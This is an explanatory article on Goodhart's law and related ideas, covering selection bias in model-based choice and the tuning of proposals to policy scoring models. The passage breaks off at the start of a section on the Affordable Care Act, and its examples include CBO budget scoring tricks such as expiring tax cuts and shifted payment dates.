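# Goodhart's law and the manipulation of publicly used economic models

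## What Goodhart's law says, and what it means to tune a proposal to a model

Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it to control events. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England between 1968 and 1985. The law matters for government because parliaments, ministries and regulators use economic models to decide which tax bills, medicines, roads and banks pass. The model turns a description of a proposal into a number, and the decision depends partly on that number. People who want the proposal to pass can often work out what improves the number and shape the proposal accordingly. When they do, a good number is weaker evidence that the proposal itself is good.

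### The British monetary episode

After Britain devalued the pound in 1967, it needed loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Fund used a demand-for-money function to help set ceilings on British credit growth. This equation predicts how much money people and firms will hold, given their incomes and interest rates. Many British economists doubted that any such equation was stable. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, describes how the Bank of England gave him the job of finding out. The results, published in 1970, showed a stable relationship for both narrow money (M1, roughly cash and current accounts) and broad money (£M3, which also includes interest-bearing bank deposits).

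The Bank concluded that if higher interest rates reliably reduced the demand for money, they could replace the direct limits on lending that had restricted the big banks since 1939. The authorities lifted the limits in September 1971. Over the next two years broad money grew by about 26 per cent a year and M1 by about 10 per cent, according to *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978), a lecture by the Bank of England's Governor. Goodhart's equation for broad money had failed within a couple of years, though the one for M1 continued to work.

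Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform itself, whereas critics blamed loose monetary policy. In his account, the freed banks competed for large deposits by paying market interest rates, until some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing the money back. Such borrowing increases broad money without anyone spending more. The Governor adds in the lecture that banks were winning back business that the old limits had driven to other lenders, and that the government was stimulating the economy at the same time.

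Similar equations went wrong in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and Goodhart noticed that the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. He turned this into a quip for a conference in Sydney in 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account in a reposted reference entry, gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation".

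"Limited" is a fair description. According to the same entry, each country tended to choose the measure of money with the most stable record up to that date. Part of the best record out of several is luck, so the chosen measure will do less well afterwards even if nobody reacts to the choice. But luck alone would only bring it back to the level of the others, and Goodhart claims it did worse than they did. If he is right, luck doesn't fully explain the result, but he gives only his impression, without a count of cases.

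The timing also suggests that the episode behind the law's name was not a case of people gaming a target. Britain had no published monetary target until 1976, and a historical study, *The long road to 1981*, finds that until 1974 the authorities seemed to care little about monetary control of any kind. On Goodhart's own reading, the Bank relied on an equation when it changed the rules for banks, and the new rules caused the equation to stop holding.

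### Strathern, Campbell and Lucas

The best-known version is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability. The rewording changes the claim. Goodhart was describing a relationship between two quantities, money and spending, where the authorities hoped to control one through the other. Strathern's sentence is about how well a single measure distinguishes good from bad. It also drops Goodhart's "tend to", which left room for some measures to remain useful after becoming targets.

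An American psychologist may have made the point before either of them. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) grew out of a talk in Hungary in May 1974, the year before the Sydney conference. What people now call Campbell's law is that the more people use a "quantitative social indicator" for decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor (Campbell, 1976, as reprinted in Campbell, 2011). Campbell's example of American police forces illustrates both kinds of corruption. Where officials judged a force by the share of crimes it solved, officers distorted the figure by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They also undermined justice by helping burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessions to other burglaries, some of which the burglars probably had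 not committed. Campbell admits that the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

The Lucas critique, from 1976, comes out of economic theory. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas assumes that people and firms look ahead when they decide what to buy, make or invest in. A new policy changes what they expect, so equations that economists fitted under the old policy no longer describe their behavior. Lucas concludes that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

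Lucas works this through for a tax credit on investment. The standard method at the time treated every such credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to lapse has a strong reason to buy its machines now. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, Lucas finds that switching on a frequent but always temporary credit would raise the capital stock firms want by about seven times as much as the standard method predicts. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about four and a half. The firms in this example aren't trying to fool a model, and they need not know the equation exists.

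The main difference between Lucas and Campbell is that Lucas's mechanism depends on ordinary foresight, whereas Campbell's depends on people who know about the indicator and have a stake in it. Goodhart's original line doesn't specify a mechanism. Strathern's sentence covers nearly everything, which helps explain its popularity but also makes it imprecise. Goodhart does mention one party Lucas leaves out, the authorities who set the target. They like to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation by the people they regulate.

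### Four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classify the ways a measure can diverge from the goal behind it. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal directly and so admits anything whose measured value reaches a cut-off.

In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus random error, so high values tend to include upward errors. A transport ministry that funds the ten road schemes with the highest estimated benefits will on average get less benefit than estimated, even if nobody inflated the estimates. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

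In the extremal variant, a relationship holds over the range that people have observed but fails outside it. Suppose a finance ministry has only ever raised tobacco duty by a few per cent at a time, and has learnt that higher duty brings in more revenue. It then triples the duty, smokers switch to smuggled cigarettes, and revenue falls, even though the ministry's estimate was accurate for small rises.

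In the causal variant, the regulator's own action changes the link between measure and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and builds so many that they slow the wind. The British reform of 1971 seems to be an example of this variant, if Goodhart's explanation of it is correct.

The adversarial variant involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. British monetary policy again provides an example. At the end of 1973 the Bank limited the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits, a scheme its staff nicknamed the "corset", and £M3 growth slowed quickly. When the authorities reintroduced the corset in 1976, Goodhart writes, the banks were better prepared and could route lending outside their own balance sheets, where £M3 did not include it. Margaret Thatcher's government then made £M3 the centrepiece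 of its economic strategy and removed the corset in the summer of 1980. Bank staff expected the diverted lending to return and raise £M3 by somewhat over 2 per cent in June, but it rose by nearly 5 per cent. Some of that may have been ordinary growth, since £M3 was already at the top of its target range, but the size of the jump suggests that banks had been arranging a good deal of lending that £M3 did not count.

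An adversary can exploit a regulator's measure without hiding anything. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the regulator's measure is M_R = G_R + X, where G_R is the regulator's goal and X is an error. The agent knows this and looks for options with a high M_A = G_A × X, where G_A is the agent's goal. If X is negative as often as positive, choosing on M_A across all options does not help the agent, because M_A is also high when G_A and X are both negative. But the regulator's cut-off on M_R removes many of the options with a negative X. Among the remaining options, a high M_A goes with a high G_A, so the regulator's cut-off helps the agent find options that serve its own goal.

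### What a policy model contains

A policy model is a set of equations and assumptions that turns a description of a proposal into an estimate of its effects. Lucas writes the standard form, before attacking it, as

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, for example employment, prices and output. The term x(t) is everything that comes from outside the system, including policy, and ε(t) is random shocks. F is the form of the equations. The parameters, θ, are numbers that economists estimate from past data and then hold fixed, such as how much investment rises when machines become one per cent cheaper. A proposal enters the model as a set of values for x. The scorekeeper, the body that runs the model and reports the result, runs the equations forward with and without the proposal, and the difference between the two runs is the estimated effect.

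Many government models are much simpler than this, spreadsheets with a few dozen lines, but they have the same parts. Inputs describe the proposal, such as the rate of a tax credit, who qualifies and when it starts. Parameters stay the same from one proposal to the next. The score is the output on which the decision depends, and often a rule sets a threshold, the score at which the decision changes from no to yes. The IMF's credit ceilings for Britain were thresholds. The demand-for-money equation turned forecasts of income and interest rates into a limit on credit, and Britain had to stay under that limit to draw the next part of its loan.

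The proposer is whoever wants the proposal to pass, such as a legislator, a ministry, a company or a bank. The proposer would most like to know the model's sensitivity, which is how much the score changes when one feature of the proposal or one assumption changes. The proposer can then work out which feature to change to raise the score the most for the least sacrifice.

### Ways to a better score

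The proposer can tune the proposal by changing its contents to raise the score without a matching gain in its true effects. Campbell gives a clear example from Texarkana, where schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind and paid the contractors according to the children's gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the final test. The lessons took place and the scores were real, but they were no longer a guide to what the children had learnt in general.

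Misreporting the inputs differs from tuning because it leaves the proposal unchanged and describes it falsely. The two often occur together. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It* recounts what Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood found in English hospitals with a four-hour limit on emergency department waits. Managers drafted in extra staff for the period of measurement, which is tuning, and also put trolleys in hallways and called them beds, which is misreporting. An auditor who checks statements against facts can catch the misreported trolleys but not the extra staff, because every statement about the staff was true.

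A proposer can also leave the proposal and its description alone and press for a change in the model, such as a more generous parameter or a new category of benefit. Such pressure is hard to judge from outside because models do contain mistakes. After £M3 overshot its target in 1980, the economist Jürg Niehans advised in a study that narrow money was the better guide, and that on this measure policy had if anything been too tight. The advice suited a government that was missing its target, but it also looks right in hindsight, since the fast growth of £M3 in the early 1980s brought no similar surge in total incomes.

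A proposer can also try several models and present the most favorable result. A developer could commission traffic forecasts from three consultants and submit only the one that best supports the project, without changing the road or lying about it. Something similar can happen with targets. Goodhart records that the government and the Bank retreated to several measures of money, narrow and broad. The more measures there are, the more likely it is that at least one looks on course.

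### Telling tuning from honest improvement

Proposers also respond to scores by improving their proposals, which is one reason for having scores. Tuning is the part of a score gain that isn't matched by a gain in the true effect, whatever the proposer's motives. Suppose a change adds ten points to the score. If the true effect also rises by ten, on the same scale, the whole gain is improvement. If the true effect rises by four, six of the ten points are tuning, and if it doesn't rise at all, all ten are tuning.

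Suppose a legislature will not pass any bill that costs more than $100 billion over ten years, and the model counts only payments made in those ten years. A bill that offers firms a tax credit worth $15 billion a year for ten years has a score of $150 billion, so it fails.

The sponsors could cut the credit to $9 billion a year. Or they could keep it at $15 billion and pay each year's credit five years late, adding 3 per cent interest a year so that firms lose nothing by waiting. Each payment then grows to about $17.4 billion. Five of the ten payments fall within the model's ten years, and the other five fall in years eleven to fifteen. The last column of the table gives the true cost as a present value, which is the sum the government would need to set aside today at 3 per cent interest to cover all the payments.

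| Version of the bill | Score (ten-year cost) | Result | True cost (present value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion a year, paid on time | $150 billion | fails | $128 billion |
| $9 billion a year, paid on time | $90 billion | passes | $77 billion |
| $15 billion a year, paid five years late with interest | $87 billion | passes | $128 billion |

The two passing bills have nearly the same score, but one costs the government two-thirds more than the other. Cutting the credit saved money while delaying it saved none, so by the test the delay's whole improvement, from $150 billion to $87 billion, is tuning. Drafters of real budget bills also use timing devices, some of them cruder than this one.

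A drafter who knew the model's sensitivity to delay would do better still. A four-year delay brings the score to $101 billion, and cutting the credit by less than 2 per cent then puts the bill under the limit. If many drafters worked this way, an unusual number of scores would sit just on the passing side of the limit, a pattern that economists call bunching. Bunching is suggestive, but it doesn't by itself prove that any particular drafter tuned a bill, because sponsors who cut their credit to $10 billion a year in good faith would also land on exactly $100 billion.

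The invented case is easy because the last column gives the true cost. Real scorekeepers don't have that figure, and they run the model because it is usually the best estimate of the true effect available at the time. The true effect may become known only years later, or never. The sponsors may also have a respectable reason for the delay, such as a tax office that needs five years to build a payment system.

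The test also gives an uncomfortable result when the model is wrong in the other direction. Suppose the model leaves out a real saving, and the sponsors rearrange the bill so that the same saving appears in a line the model includes. This counts as tuning because the score improves and the true effect does not, even though the score is now more accurate.

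## How choosing by an imperfect score produces proposals that only look good

Scores can mislead even when every proposer is honest and nobody outside the government knows how the policy model works. Write each proposal's score as

S = V + E,

where V is the proposal's true value, in the same units as the score, and E is the model's error. The error is positive when the model overrates the proposal and negative when it underrates it. The scorekeeper sees S but cannot see how much of it is V and how much is E. Manheim and Garrabrant use this equation for their regressional variant, and most of what follows comes from changing the assumptions about E.

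### Picking the best of many

Suppose first that a proposal's value V and the model's error E are unrelated, and that each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one). The model is then right on average across all proposals.

A government scores 100 such proposals and picks the one with the highest score. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 2.51 as the average largest value among 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. Each score is the sum of two independent draws, the proposal's value V and the error E, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, and the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. Since V and E have the same distribution, a high score is on average half value and half error. The winner's value therefore averages about 1.8, and error accounts for the other half of its score.

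With 10,000 proposals, the winner scores about 5.4 on average but is worth about 2.7. The larger pool produces a better winner, but also a bigger overestimate of its value.

The one-half comes from the assumption that errors vary as much as true values do. In general, the real share of a high score is a/(a + b), where a is the variance of the true values (the square of their standard deviation) and b is the variance of the errors. If the standard deviation of the errors is half that of the true values, 80 per cent of the winning score is real.

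### The optimizer's curse and its correction

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this selection effect its usual name. In its simplest illustration, someone chooses among three options whose true value is zero, using unbiased estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2.

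The disappointment shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because the option with the highest score is then usually the best one. If the three true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and if they are two apart it is 0.21. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007). A fault in their simulation had produced 0.22 and 0.05 in the original article, so the disappointment shrinks more slowly than that article suggests.

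The winner's curse in auctions and tenders arises in the same way. When several builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder is likely to be the one who underestimated the cost the most.

*The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, points out that choosing the top-scoring proposal is usually sound, even though the forecast of what it will deliver is too high. The best-scoring of the 100 proposals is worth 1.8, whereas one picked at random is worth zero on average, so a government that ignored the scores because they were inflated would do much worse.

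Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the score as evidence and use Bayes' rule to combine it with what was already known about similar proposals. With normal distributions, this moves each score towards the average by multiplying its distance from the average by a/(a + b), where a is the variance of the true values and b is the variance of the score's error. If all errors are equally variable, the forecasts change but the ranking doesn't. If some scores are much less certain than others, the choice can change too. Suppose true values have an average of zero and a variance of one. A road scheme on a well-studied route scores 3, with an error variance of 0.25, and a novel scheme scores 4, with an error variance of 4. The corrected estimates are 2.4 for the scheme on the well-studied route and 0.8 for the novel one.

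Companies that run many experiments face the same problem because they tend to launch whatever tested best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a correction of this type reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

A firm with thousands of past experiments can estimate how large its errors tend to be, but a scorekeeper who has never compared old scores with outcomes has to guess, and the accuracy of the correction depends on that guess. The correction also assumes that errors are random. If proposers start tuning their proposals to the score, the errors become larger and mostly positive, and a correction based on earlier proposals will be too small.

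### Checking a choice with the model that made it

Running the model again won't reveal the overestimate, because it repeats the same error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested how much this matters by simulating the placement of refugees in American cities. Their data resembled a real setting, except that no way of placing people could change the expected employment rate. They trained a model on the data, used it to choose placements, and estimated the benefit with model-based methods. The estimated gain in employment was around 60 per cent, although the true gain was zero.

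Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22 to 75 per cent using similar methods. The simulation shows that these methods could report large gains whether or not the gains were real, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false. One of the teams has since started on estimates that don't depend on the model, and its preliminary results look promising. Researchers commonly measure an improvement with the same kind of model they used to choose the decision. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from a decade of the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, the researchers measured the improvement this way, and in 35 they used exactly the same model.

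A model that is accurate on average can still lead to a bad choice. In a version of Bastani and colleagues' mathematical example, the benefit of a subsidy rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the subsidy goes from nothing to 99 per cent of costs, then falls sharply back to 0 at 100 per cent. An analyst fits a straight line to data from the whole range. The line's typical error is only about 6 points, but the line keeps rising, so it predicts the highest benefit, 99.5, for the full subsidy, where the true benefit is zero. Choosing the subsidy with the highest predicted benefit therefore selects from the one small region where the model is badly wrong.

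### When more selection stops helping

With normal errors, picking from a larger pool always brought some improvement. Whether that holds in general depends largely on how common very large errors are. Extreme values are very rare in thin-tailed distributions, such as the normal distribution or human heights, and more common in heavy-tailed ones, such as power laws or city sizes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out what happens to true value as the cut-off on the score rises. When value and error are both normally distributed, a proposal that scores 10 might have a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because an error of 10 is much rarer than two draws of 5. A very high score therefore indicates a very high value. The score gets worse at ranking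 the proposals above the cut-off against one another, but they show that this happens extremely slowly.

Now suppose that true values lie between 0 and 1, while errors follow a power law in which probability density is proportional to the error's size raised to the power −3.5. A proposal that scores 100 must have an error between 99 and 100. An error of 99 is only about 4 per cent more likely than an error of 100, so a true value of 1 is hardly more likely than a true value of 0. Such proposals are on average about as good as ones picked at random. At lower cut-offs, most errors are small and selection favours proposals with higher true values. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the selected proposals therefore rises at first, then falls back towards the average for all proposals.

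El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart effect, meaning that further selection does harm. In a weak effect it only stops helping, as in their example with exponentially distributed errors, where the average true value levels off. They suggest that with heavy-tailed errors, even a score that correlates 0.99 with true value may be unsafe for selecting fewer than about the top 14 per cent. But if true values have the heavier tail, because a few proposals are far better than the rest, the score remains an excellent guide among the top-scoring proposals.

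These results mostly assume that errors are unrelated to true values. Things can get worse if the biggest overestimates belong to the worst proposals. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example about text written by an AI system, though the arithmetic would work for anything. There are three possible outputs:

| Output | How often it occurs | True value | Score |
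|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across random outputs, the correlation between score and value is 0.88. A single random output has a value of 0.74 on average. Taking the best-scoring of five raises this average to 0.84, mainly because A usually scores higher than B. Taking the best-scoring of a hundred lowers it to 0.47, because C probably appears among the hundred and always scores highest.

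Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence more systematically. When values and errors are both normal and have covariance c (a measure of how far they move together), the real share of a very high score becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

When the variances are equal, the share is still one-half, whatever the covariance. When true values vary more than errors, the share is always positive, so the true value keeps rising with the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. When errors vary more, the share can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, and proposals with higher scores are worse on average even though no tail is heavy.

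In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example with heavy-tailed errors, the lowest possible true value is zero, and larger errors tend to fall on less valuable proposals. As the cut-off rises, the average true value of the selected proposals falls towards zero. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail of the errors is lighter. If the density of the errors falls with the third power of their size, doubling a high cut-off reduces the average true value to about a quarter, and with the fifth power to about a sixteenth. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a fall to the lowest possible value "strong" and the earlier case of a fall back to the average "weak".

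All these theorems describe what happens as selection becomes endlessly strict, but a ministry may have only a few dozen options. Their assumption about how a proposal's scoring error relates to its quality seems more relevant in practice. When proposers can influence their own scores, the sponsor of a weak proposal most needs an error in its favor.

### Searching for the error on purpose

A proposer can design a proposal to score well instead of relying on luck. Suppose a training bill has two features: x₁, the teaching it pays for, and x₂, paperwork that the model mistakenly counts as teaching. The bill's true value is x₁, so the true weights are (1, 0). Its score is x₁ + x₂, so the model's weights are (1, 1). The constraint x₁² + x₂² = 1 represents limited resources and means that every possible bill, drawn as an arrow on a graph, has a length of one.

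The best honest bill puts all its effort into teaching, so it scores 1 and is worth 1. The bill with the highest score splits its effort evenly, with x₁ = x₂ = 0.71. It scores 1.41 but is worth 0.71. By the test for tuning, the whole 0.41 gain in score is tuning, because the true value fell by 0.29.

The intermediate steps show why a little tuning is tempting. The angle in the table is how far the arrow has turned from the honest bill.

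| Angle | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10° | 1.16 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 1.37 | 0.87 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The first 10 degrees raise the score by 0.16 and lower the true value by less than 0.02, while the last 15 degrees raise the score by less than 0.05 and lower the true value by 0.16. A sponsor who cares about teaching would probably stop early, but one who must outscore rivals has a reason to continue through the last 15 degrees.

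*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) describes the quality of a measure by the angle between it and the goal. The cosine of this "goal angle" is the value to society of an activity aimed entirely at the measure. Here the angle is 45 degrees and the cosine is 0.71, as in the table. At 90 degrees the activity has no value, and beyond that it does harm.

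The angle widens as the model makes more mistakes. If the model wrongly counts ten useless features instead of one, each with a weight of 1, the highest-scoring bill is worth only 0.30. This is one reason to be wary of very detailed models, although extra detail can also correct mistakes.

A model can also leave out something valuable, and a proposer who maximises the score will then sacrifice it. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, that compete for the same resources. True value is the sum of the two, but only happiness counts towards the score. Maximising the score drives beauty to zero and leaves a total of about 4.25, whereas the best feasible total is about 6.6. This is worse than doing nothing for a society that began with 3 of each good, a total of 6, but slightly better for one that began with 2 of each, a total of 4. Neth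 concludes that maximising such a measure eventually makes things worse than the status quo if the status quo contains so much of some neglected good that gains elsewhere could not make up for losing all of it.

### What knowing the weights is worth

A proposer who doesn't know the model's weights can still experiment. Suppose a proposal has 100 features, again with a total length of one, and the model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The best of 10,000 random proposals would on average reach a little under 40 per cent of the maximum score. A proposer who knows the weights can reach the maximum on the first attempt by putting effort into each feature in proportion to its weight.

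A cleverer way to experiment is to change one feature at a time and see how the score moves. For a model this simple, about 100 exact scores are enough to work out all 100 weights. Keeping a model secret therefore gives little protection if the scorekeeper will promptly score any number of drafts. Secrecy works better when scores are rounded, slow to arrive or expensive, or when the model has many interactions between features.

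A sponsor who knows the weights can also target the model's errors. The training bill's sponsor can find by trial and error that paperwork raises the score, but reading the model shows that this happens because it counts paperwork as teaching. An outside critic who reads the same line can ask the scorekeeper to correct it.

### Thresholds and bunching

Many rules don't reward the highest score, only one that reaches a threshold. Let T be the threshold, and let s be the score of the version that a proposer would submit if there were no threshold. Suppose that passing is worth B to the proposer, and that each extra point costs c in concessions, delay or consultants' fees. A proposer who starts below the threshold will close the gap if

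c(T − s) ≤ B,

which means that the gap is at most B/c points. Since extra points beyond T bring nothing, the proposer stops there.

Suppose 1,000 proposals have original scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, ten for every point. The threshold is 60, and closing a gap of up to 5 points is worthwhile, so the 50 proposals between 55 and 60 all move to 60. This bunching leaves 60 proposals instead of 10 in the band from 60 to 61, and none in the band from 55 to 60.

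Economists first used bunching to study how people respond to taxes. In *Bunching*, Kleven (2016) reviews its spread to other subjects and distinguishes kinks, where the slope of the available choices changes, from notches, where the level jumps. A pass mark is a notch because a single point can turn a fail into a pass.

Real patterns are usually blurrier than the invented one. Costs differ between proposers, and someone who can predict the score only to within 3 points will aim above 60 and may still fall short. A sharp spike therefore suggests that proposers could predict their scores accurately or adjust them after seeing them. The lack of a spike doesn't rule out tuning, because proposers may have had to guess their scores.

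Measuring a spike requires estimating how many proposals would have landed there anyway, which nobody observes. Neighboring scores can guide the estimate, but they may mislead if proposals cluster for some other reason, such as a habit of using round numbers. How much researchers can infer from the size of a spike is a difficult question even for income tax, and *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) examines it in that setting.

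A real spike shows that someone responded to the threshold, but they may have done so by honestly improving the proposal, as with the tax-credit bills. The scorekeeper might also have given borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. Even a tuned proposal may be worth having if the threshold was stricter than it needed to be.

Later outcomes can help separate these explanations. If none of the 50 proposals improved in substance, tuning makes them fall short of their scores by an average of 2.5 points, and all proposals scoring from 60 to 61 fall short by an average of about 2.1. Luck also produces shortfalls, but these should grow gradually as scores rise. It would be a sign of tuning if proposals that just passed fell clearly further short of their scores than those a few points higher.

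## Cost estimates in the United States Congress

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is a nonpartisan agency that estimates how bills before the United States Congress would change federal spending, revenue and deficits. Congress created it in 1974, and by law it must produce an estimate, called a score, for nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves. For changes to income, payroll, estate and excise taxes, CBO has to use estimates from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), which has members from both chambers. Members of Congress often wait for the score before deciding how to vote, so sponsors have a strong reason to care about it.

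### How a bill gets its score

CBO first projects the federal budget over ten years on the assumption that current laws will generally stay in place. This projection is the baseline. CBO then estimates how the bill would change it, a process that CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes. In simplified form, the score is

S = Σ [D(t, bill) − D(t, baseline)], summed over years t = 1 to 10,

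where D is the federal deficit in year t. A positive score is a cost and a negative one is a saving.

The budget rules give a dollar the same weight in any of the first ten years and ignore everything after that. They also ignore interest. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, gives an example in *Playing By the (Budget) Rules*, its catalogue of 20 budget gimmicks. A law that added $100 billion to the deficit in 2018 and cut it by $100 billion in 2027 would cost $28 billion in extra interest, but the rules would count its cost as zero.

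CBO has to take each bill as written and may not guess what a later Congress will do. It also has little freedom over the baseline, because budget law fixes most of the assumptions, as the Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline* explains. If a tax cut has an end date, the baseline must show it ending, even if members of Congress expect to renew it.

Most scores are "conventional" estimates, which allow for changes in behavior but hold the size of the economy fixed. If Congress changed a farm subsidy, for instance, CBO would estimate how much more or less farmers would grow. A "dynamic" estimate adds the effects of a larger or smaller economy, such as extra revenue from people who work more after a tax cut. Supporters argue that dynamic estimates are more accurate and make rival proposals easier to compare, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Elmendorf (2015),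 a former CBO director, would use them for major spending and tax proposals, but not when CBO and JCT lack the time or tools for a careful analysis. The results depend heavily on assumptions about growth, so a sponsor who could choose those assumptions could improve a bill's score with little or no change to the bill itself. CRFB estimates that a difference of 0.1 percentage points in growth can change ten-year deficits by about $300 billion.

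CBO's scores are officially advisory, and the Budget Committees of the two chambers decide whether a bill breaks the budget rules. The score matters most under a procedure called reconciliation. Most major bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. It must meet the targets in that year's budget resolution and satisfy the Byrd rule, which bars it from adding to deficits in any year after the period the resolution covers. For a party with 51 senators, passing a bill can therefore depend on keeping its score within these limits.

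Sarin's *Broken Budgeting* cites a study of congressional drafters by the law professors Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck, which found that drafters routinely change a bill's text to bring it within a budget goal. In tax and spending programs, one drafter said, "you live and die by the score." Drafters can learn a lot about CBO's models by asking. CBO publishes the code of some models and only outlines of others, but it answers thousands of requests for help each year and often gives committee staff preliminary estimates of drafts, sometimes in confidence. This resembles the proposer who changes one feature at a time and sees how the score changes. The same help is also useful to drafters who want to reduce a bill's actual cost.

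### Tax cuts with an end date

President George W. Bush's 2001 tax law lowered income tax rates in steps over five years and phased in other provisions over as long as nine. It reduced the estate tax gradually between 2002 and 2007 and abolished it in 2010. Every provision was due to expire by the end of 2010.

The slow start lowered the ten-year score. CRFB reports that the total stayed under $1.35 trillion, although the cuts cost nearly $190 billion in 2010 alone. The estate tax provisions cost $138 billion over ten years, $54 billion of it in the last year. According to a Congressional Research Service report in Tax Notes, Congress also used the end date to avoid violating the Byrd rule.

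The cuts did not end on schedule, and most were still in force at the end of 2012. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calculated in *Budget Deal Makes Permanent 82 Percent of President Bush’s Tax Cuts* that a law President Obama signed in January 2013 made 82 per cent of them permanent. Making all of them permanent would have cost $3.4 trillion over 2013–2022, two and a half times the original figure, partly because the cuts would have applied in full throughout a later decade with a larger economy.

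It is hard to say how much of this was tuning. A tax cut that really ends after ten years costs less than a permanent one, so the original score was a fair estimate of the law as written. It was misleading only as an estimate of what the sponsors expected to happen. CBO cannot base a score on such expectations, and in 2001 the sponsors could not be certain who would control Congress in 2010.

Policymakers' intentions were clearer in 2017, when President Trump's first tax law set most of its individual tax cuts to expire after 2025. CRFB writes that the end date helped keep the official cost estimate under $1.5 trillion and prevent the law from adding to long-term deficits, while policymakers insisted that they did not intend to let the cuts lapse. CRFB warned that the real cost could reach $2.2 trillion. Congress extended the cuts in 2025.

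### A drug benefit, pensions and due dates

In 2003 President Bush asked for a prescription drug benefit in Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, and set a ceiling of $400 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the final bill would cost $395 billion. According to *Gaming the Congressional Budget Office* (Saldin 2014), the cost was just over $10 billion for the first two years combined, $40 billion for the fourth year and $65 billion for the tenth, and annual costs were expected to pass $100 billion soon afterwards. After the bill became law, it emerged that the administration had withheld its own estimate of $534 billion.

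The score was just under the ceiling and costs rose throughout the ten-year window, which suggests that the bill was tuned to fit under it. The slow start made the benefit look cheaper than it would be in the long run. However, CBO's projection was much too high, so the true ten-year cost was well below the ceiling.

Pension smoothing also takes advantage of the budget window, though less obviously. A law temporarily lets companies contribute less to their workers' pension funds. Because these contributions are tax-deductible, the companies pay more tax at first. They have to make up the missing contributions later, and their tax bills then fall. Congress used pension smoothing in 2012, 2014 and 2015 to pay for highways and other spending.

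The 2014 version was scored as saving $6.4 billion. CRFB breaks this down into a gain of $19 billion in the first seven years and a loss of almost $13 billion in the rest of the window, with at least another $7 billion likely to be lost after it. Over the whole period, the government gains roughly nothing. Nearly all the savings are tuning, much as in the invented example of the tax credit paid five years late, but they were used to offset real spending.

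A cruder method is to change the timing of payments or cuts so that more savings fall within the period the estimate covers. In 2015 Congress needed savings by the end of fiscal year 2025, so it moved the due date for certain pension insurance premiums in 2025 from 2 October to 15 September. Because the federal fiscal year starts on 1 October, this moved the payments from year eleven to year ten and counted as $2.6 billion in savings. The new due date has no apparent purpose other than improving the score. The same law compressed a full year of cuts to Medicare payments into six months, which moved about $5 billion of savings into the ten-year period.

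### The Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, President Obama's health reform, was a much larger case of writing a bill to get a desired cost estimate. It expanded Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, subsidised private insurance for others, and required most people to have insurance or pay a penalty. Democratic leaders had promised that it would not add to the deficit.

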